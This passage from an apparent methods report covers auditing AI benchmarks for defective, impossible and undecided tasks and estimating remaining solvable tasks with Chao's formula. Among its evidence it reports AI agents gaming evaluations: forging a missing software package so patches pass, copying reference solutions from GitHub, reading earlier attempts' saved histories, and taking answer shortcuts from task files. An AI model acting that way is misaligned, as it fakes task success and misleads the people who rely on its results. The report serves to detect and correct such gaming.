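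These rates don't carry over directly to ordinary benchmarks, because a model in *ImpossibleBench* can read the tests that SWE-bench hides.

Planted tasks can also have unintended defects. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of the 348 one-off tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because the altered test files were broken, and some would not compile. A broken test file can prevent a model from passing by cheating, so counting these tasks makes spurious passes look rarer than they are. If GPT-5's 54.0% pass rate covered all 348 conflicting tasks and GPT-5 passed none of the 66 broken ones, its rate on the other 282 would be about 67%.

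### Tasks that remain undecided

Some tasks, most clearly open problems in mathematics, have no known solution and no proof that they are impossible. FrontierMath: Open Problems, another Epoch AI benchmark, has 50 problems that ask for something a program can check, such as a graph with certain properties. If no such graph exists, nobody can solve the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the benchmark's own estimate that 10% to 40% of its problems, or 5 to 20, are unsolvable, but nobody knows which ones.

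The checking programs aren't fully reliable either. Epoch AI removed two of the problems in July 2026 because their programs were too likely to miss correct solutions. When a program accepts an AI system's solution, Epoch AI adds it to the main results only after a mathematician confirms it, according to *About FrontierMath* (2026).

Accepting disproofs removes much but not all of this uncertainty. A conjecture may be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case the task would be impossible because neither a proof nor a disproof can be derived from them.

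The Erdős conjectures also show the risk of labelling open problems unsolvable because attempts on them failed. After all of Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts, GPT-6 Astra had not settled 63 of the 68 conjectures, including 56 on which it had completed two to five attempts each. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks solutions from any source, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026. At least 12 of the 63 were therefore solvable, including at least 5 of the 56 that the model had repeatedly failed to settle.

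Auditors therefore need a third label, *undecided*, alongside *solvable* and *impossible*. It should come with a date and the evidence so far, because a new solution or proof can change it. The label suits open problems, the 689 uncertain questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and software tasks where reviewers can't agree whether a careful engineer could infer a missing detail.

A task that no human has done may also need this label, but only if nothing else proves that someone could do it. Benchmark builders can avoid this by choosing tasks with known but unpublished solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom describe one such project, First Proof, whose contributors supplied problems they had already solved in their own research. However, there are few of these problems, and they may not be hard enough for the best AI systems.

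## How should the remaining solvable tasks be estimated after an audit?

An audit and an unseen-species formula each supply part of the answer. The audit estimates how many unsolved tasks are sound, and the formula estimates how many of those the present systems could solve. To combine them, auditors can work in this order:

1. Decide what counts as a pass, and regrade or rerun any attempt that doesn't fit.
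2. Review a random sample of the unsolved tasks, every task with only one or two passes, and a sample of the rest.
3. Label each reviewed task sound, defective or undecided.
4. Delete or repair the defective tasks.
5. Count the singletons and doubletons again.
6. Apply the formula and report a range.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

Results from different teams are comparable only if the teams worked under the same rules. Time limits alone can change which tasks look unsolved. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows this for Terminal-Bench, whose tasks an AI agent does by typing commands into a computer. Under the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with one scaffold than with another. Most of that gap disappeared when the limits were 32 times as long. More than half of all failed attempts under the standard limits had run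 out of time.

The rules also have to specify what a system may look up and where the grader runs. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe a leading model that copied the reference solution from GitHub word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. Once they blocked GitHub, only 237 of those 351 still passed. A few agents that couldn't download a software package forged one in their working environment. Their patches passed the tests there but failed when Dan and colleagues regraded them in a clean copy.

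Attempts should also start from a clean state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the saved history of earlier attempts.

### Choosing which tasks to review

In the 200-task example, six teams solved 120 tasks and left 80 unsolved. Suppose that all six worked under the same rules, and that auditors now review 40 of the 80, chosen at random. They find that 24 of the 40 (60%) are defective, which suggests that about 48 of the 80 are. The 95% margin of error is:

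> margin = 1.96 × U × √[p(1 − p) ÷ (n − 1) × (1 − n ÷ U)]

U is the number of unsolved tasks, n is the number reviewed, and p is the share of reviewed tasks found defective. If U = 80, n = 40 and p = 0.6, the estimate is 48 defective tasks with a margin of about 9, so the true number is probably between 39 and 57. The factor 1 − n ÷ U is the finite-population correction, which accounts for the fact that the auditors have already reviewed half of the tasks and only the other half is uncertain. Without it, the margin would be about 12.

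With the same defect rate, a sample of 20 would give a margin of about 15, and a sample of 60 would give a margin of about 5. Reviewing all 80 would remove the sampling error but not the reviewers' mistakes.

The sample has to be random. Auditors find more defects per hour if they start with the tasks that look most suspicious, but they can't apply the defect rate among those tasks to the rest. They also can't skip the review and just count suspicious tasks, because the count can depend on which models are used to flag them. Hu and colleagues flag questions on which weaker models beat stronger ones. In a set of grade-school maths problems, they flagged 3.8% using one family of models and 28.1% using a mixed group.

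Auditors need to check every task with one or two passes, not just a sample, because the formula depends on the exact number of each. The example has 20 singletons and 16 doubletons, so they need to read the passing solutions to 36 tasks. Suppose they find that 10 of the singletons are spurious, all on defective tasks, and that every doubleton is genuine.

### The example after the audit

The auditors now delete the 10 falsely solved tasks, which leaves 110 solved. About 32 of the 80 unsolved tasks are sound, so the benchmark has about 142 sound tasks. With 10 singletons and 16 doubletons, Chao's formula gives 5/6 × 100 ÷ 32, or about 3. Systems like those in the record could therefore solve at least about 3 of the 32 sound unsolved tasks, which leaves at most about 29 that they could not.

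Because of sampling error, the number of sound unsolved tasks could be anywhere from 23 to 41. The usual 95% interval for Chao's estimate of the number of reachable tasks runs from about 1 to 12, but the true number could be higher because the estimate is a lower bound.

The near-term forecast is easier to check. Another similar team should solve about one more sound task, and six more teams should together solve between two and four. Before the audit, the same calculations gave two or three tasks for the next team and about eight for six more teams.

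If the 10 spurious passes had instead been on sound tasks, for instance because a team had copied the answers from the web, the auditors would cancel the passes but keep the tasks and count them as unsolved. That would make 110 solved out of about 152, with 42 sound tasks unsolved.

### Why auditing only the failures misleads

An audit that starts from models' failures mostly misses weak tests, which wrongly raise the score. It removes tasks that lower the score, so every correction favours the models.

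| | No audit | Only unsolved tasks audited | Singletons and doubletons audited too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks counted | 200 | 152 | 142 |
| Solved | 120 (60%) | 120 (79%) | 110 (77%) |
| Unsolved | 80 | 32 | 32 |
| Further tasks in reach, at least | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Beyond reach, at most | 70 | 22 | 29 |

The score is nearly the same in the last two columns, but the estimate of the remaining solvable tasks falls by three-quarters. Someone who looked only at the score could easily conclude that checking the passes wasn't worth the effort.

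Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, checked both the failures and the successes on CORE-Bench Hard, a 45-task benchmark on reproducing published papers. For answers the grader had marked wrong, they looked for signs that the agent had done the work. For those marked right, they checked whether the agent had really reproduced the paper and done the final calculation. They also checked whether an agent could read the answer from a file that came with the task. They found 15 tasks with errors such as wrong answer keys, and 20 that allowed shortcuts. An audit of the failures alone could have missed most of the shortcuts.

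In the 200-task example, the auditors haven't reviewed the 84 tasks with three or more passes. Suppose they review a random 28 and find that weak tests explain the passes on 4 of them. That suggests about 12 such tasks among the 84, give or take about 9. Without those 12, the teams would have solved 98 of about 130 sound tasks. Deleting the 12 wouldn't change Chao's estimate, but better tests might turn some of them into singletons and raise the estimate.

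### Undecided tasks and reviewers' mistakes

The example so far assumes that the reviewers were certain about every task. Suppose instead that, of the 40 unsolved tasks in the sample, they label 24 defective and 10 sound, and can't decide on the other 6. If all 6 are sound, about 48 of all 80 unsolved tasks are defective, as before. If all 6 are defective, about 60 are. Adding the sampling error to both ends gives a range of about 39 to 68 defective tasks, compared with 39 to 57 when every label was certain. That leaves between about 12 and 41 sound unsolved tasks.

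Undecided singletons also make the estimate less certain. If the auditors can't tell whether 4 of the 10 remaining singletons are genuine, Chao's estimate lies between about 1 and 3.

The simplest way to report such doubts is to calculate each result twice. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) does this for the leaderboards of SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2. One version excludes every task with a major or minor flag, and the other excludes only those with major flags. OpenAI likewise published the counts from both of its reviews of SWE-Bench Pro.

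Reviewers also make mistakes without knowing it. They flag the defective tasks they catch and some sound ones by mistake, so:

> share flagged = d × c + (1 − d) × w

Here d is the true share of defective tasks, c is the share of defective tasks that reviewers catch, and w is the share of sound tasks they wrongly flag. Solving for d gives (share flagged − w) ÷ (c − w). The table applies this formula to the 60% that reviewers flagged in the example.

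| Defective tasks caught | Sound tasks wrongly flagged | Defective among the 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 48 |
| 90% | 10% | 50 |
| 80% | 5% | 59 |
| 95% | 25% | 40 |

The two kinds of mistake can nearly cancel out, as in the second row, but auditors can't assume they will. To estimate c and w, they could mix in some tasks whose status they already know, or have other experts review part of the sample again.

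In practice, audits can have high error rates. Buchanan and colleagues compared their AI-assisted audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the 28 tasks, out of 89, that the maintainers eventually repaired. Their percentages imply that the audit flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28. It missed the other 8 and wrongly flagged 15 of the 61 tasks that were not repaired. With those error rates, the estimate of 48 defective tasks would become about 60. The true error rates may be even higher, because the audit helped determine which 28 tasks were repaired.

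Results were better on another collection, an early version of Harbor-Index with 80 tasks. The AI workflow examined 34 randomly chosen tasks and flagged 14 as defective. People then reviewed all 34, confirming 12 of the flags and finding at least 3 defective tasks that the workflow had missed. The sample therefore contained at least 15 defective tasks, which suggests roughly 35 among the full 80, give or take 10.

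Human reviewers also reject many flags. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues had 23 software engineers check the 200 tasks that two AI-assisted audits had flagged, and the engineers rejected the flags on 45 of them. More than half of the rejected flags had claimed that the instructions gave away the solution.

Defects that reviewers miss are harder to measure, because somebody has to find them first. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tests AI auditors on 12 defects in a benchmark of 102 scientific tasks. The benchmark's developers had confirmed all 12, but there may be others that nobody has found, so an auditor that catches all 12 could still be missing many.

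### Deleting or repairing defective tasks

Deleting a defective task is quick and needs no new runs, but auditors can delete only the tasks they have identified. In the example, they identified 24 defective tasks in the sample of 40, which is enough to estimate that 48 unsolved tasks are defective. To delete the rest, they would have to review the other 40 unsolved tasks as well.

Deleting flagged tasks can also remove the hardest sound ones, because reviewers may mistake a difficult task for a broken one. If they wrongly flagged a quarter of the 32 sound unsolved tasks, deletion would remove 8. The number of tasks beyond reach would then seem to fall from 29 to 21, even though no system had improved.

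Deleting flagged tasks can leave a benchmark with too few hard ones, even when every flag is right. Of the 28 tasks that needed repair in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 19 were rated hard, 7 medium and 2 easy. Buchanan and colleagues argue for repairing tasks instead of filtering them out, and they ran 19 agents on the old and repaired versions. In five of the repaired tasks, the pass rate rose from at most 15% to over 50%. Other repairs lowered the pass rate because they removed credit for incorrect work.

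Dan and colleagues chose between repairing and deleting a task according to where the fault lay. If a hidden test checked something that the instructions didn't mention, they added it to the instructions without describing the original developer's implementation. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution then had to pass the tests using only the new instructions. If the fault was in the tests, they usually deleted the task, since changing a test to suit the instructions would change what the benchmark measures. Of the original 731 tasks, they repaired 391 and deleted 89.

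One repair concerned a program that lists the applications on a Mac. When the program couldn't read an application's name, the instructions told it to use the folder's name, which was `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample`. No system had passed in earlier tests, but all five systems that tried the task passed after the instructions mentioned removing the `.app` ending.

Auditors can remove only the faulty part of a task instead of discarding the whole task. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites ELT-Bench-Verified, a revised data engineering benchmark that excludes columns with unreliable reference values and still grades the rest.

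A repaired task is a new task, so the old results no longer count and every team has to try it again. Suppose the auditors repair the 24 defective tasks they found, and all six teams could solve the same 12 repaired versions. If all six try again, those 12 tasks have six passes each and Chao's estimate stays at about 3. If only one team tries again, the 12 tasks have one pass each and become singletons. The number of singletons then rises from 10 to 22 and the estimate rises to about 13, even though the teams are no more or less capable than before. If some teams can't repeat their runs, the auditors should leave the repaired tasks out of the estimate.

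If a repair affects only the grader, however, and the fault didn't influence what the systems did, the auditors can regrade each team's saved work. In SWE-Bench Pro, for example, the old grader failed 44 runs by two systems because it couldn't add its tests to a file that the systems had also edited. The repaired grader doesn't have this problem.

Auditors who want to estimate what remains shouldn't select repaired tasks by how well AI systems do on them. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) repaired broken tasks, then dropped those that had become too easy and those that were still broken. This suited their aim of making a short, difficult benchmark. But it removed tasks because systems could solve them, so the 82 that remain can't show how much of the original collection is still unsolved.

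### Should maintainers discard tasks that every model fails?

When every model fails a task, the task is often defective. Anthropic advises that when leading models never pass in 100 attempts, this is "most often a signal of a broken task, not an incapable agent". Results for SWE-Bench Pro support this. Dan and colleagues repaired the instructions for 27 tasks. Every system had failed the same 18 before the repairs, and all the leading systems solved 15 afterwards.

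The opposite case depends on how many hard tasks survive a review. Shi and colleagues collected tasks from 54 benchmarks on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of their attempts. Human reviewers rejected roughly one third of the hardest candidates as broken. If that rate is typical, discarding all the hardest tasks would remove about two other tasks for every broken one. The comparison isn't exact, because an AI auditor had already removed many candidates, and models had sometimes passed the ones that remained.

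A discard rule would also have done badly on ARC-AGI-3, where models at first failed almost everything but people had completed every game.

None of these groups deletes a task just because all models fail it. Anthropic recommends rechecking such a task's instructions and grader, and says tests of new abilities should start with a low pass rate. Dan and colleagues had engineers check every flag. Shi and colleagues let an AI auditor reject tasks before people saw them, but its criteria were whether the grader matched the instructions and whether the difficulty was genuine.

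Much of the disagreement comes from people using the benchmark for different purposes. Discarding the unsolved tasks doesn't affect a ranking of today's models, because a task that every model fails can't separate them. But a forecaster needs those tasks to estimate what AI systems could still solve. In the 200-task example, discarding all 80 unsolved tasks would remove about 48 defective tasks and about 32 sound ones. The combined score on the remaining 120 tasks would be 100%, so the benchmark would appear to have no room for improvement.

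For a forecast, a long run of failures is a good reason to review a task early, but only evidence about the task itself justifies deleting it. Auditors who review these tasks first should keep them separate from the random sample, or they will overestimate the defect rate.

### When to give no estimate

Even when the audit is sound, the record of passes can be too weak for Chao's formula, for example because it has too few doubletons. With 10 singletons, the formula gives about 42 further tasks if there is one doubleton, 21 if there are two and 10 if there are four. A single extra pass could therefore halve the estimate. There seems to be no accepted minimum number of doubletons, but auditors can check how much the estimate changes when they add or remove one. They can also compare the interval around the estimate with the number of sound tasks available. With four doubletons, the interval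 runs from about 2 to 45, but only 32 sound tasks are available, so the formula shows little more than that some tasks are probably still solvable.

Another reason is that the teams have too much in common. Teams that use the same model aren't independent, even if their scaffolds differ. Dan and colleagues ran three models with three scaffolds each, and the choice of model explained about nine times as much of the variation in results as the choice of scaffold. Across 54 benchmarks, Shi and colleagues found that the model mattered about five times as much as the scaffold. Auditors can treat teams with the same model as one team, which passes a task if any of its members did. If that leaves only two or three teams, auditors have too little to compare. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports very wide uncertainty for USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, because so few combinations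 of model and scaffold had attempted it.

Leaked solutions are the most serious obstacle. Dan and colleagues cite a separate revision of SWE-Bench Pro in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. Teams can repeat their runs without web access, but a model can still use solutions it memorized in training. If auditors can't tell which of the 20 singletons in the example came from leaks, anywhere from 0 to 20 could be genuine. With 16 doubletons, Chao's estimate could then range from 0 to 10, and leaks among the doubletons would widen that range.

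In all three situations, auditors can still report how many unsolved tasks are sound. In the example, they estimate about 32, with a range of 23 to 41. They based this estimate on reading the tasks, so it holds even if the pattern of passes is uninformative.
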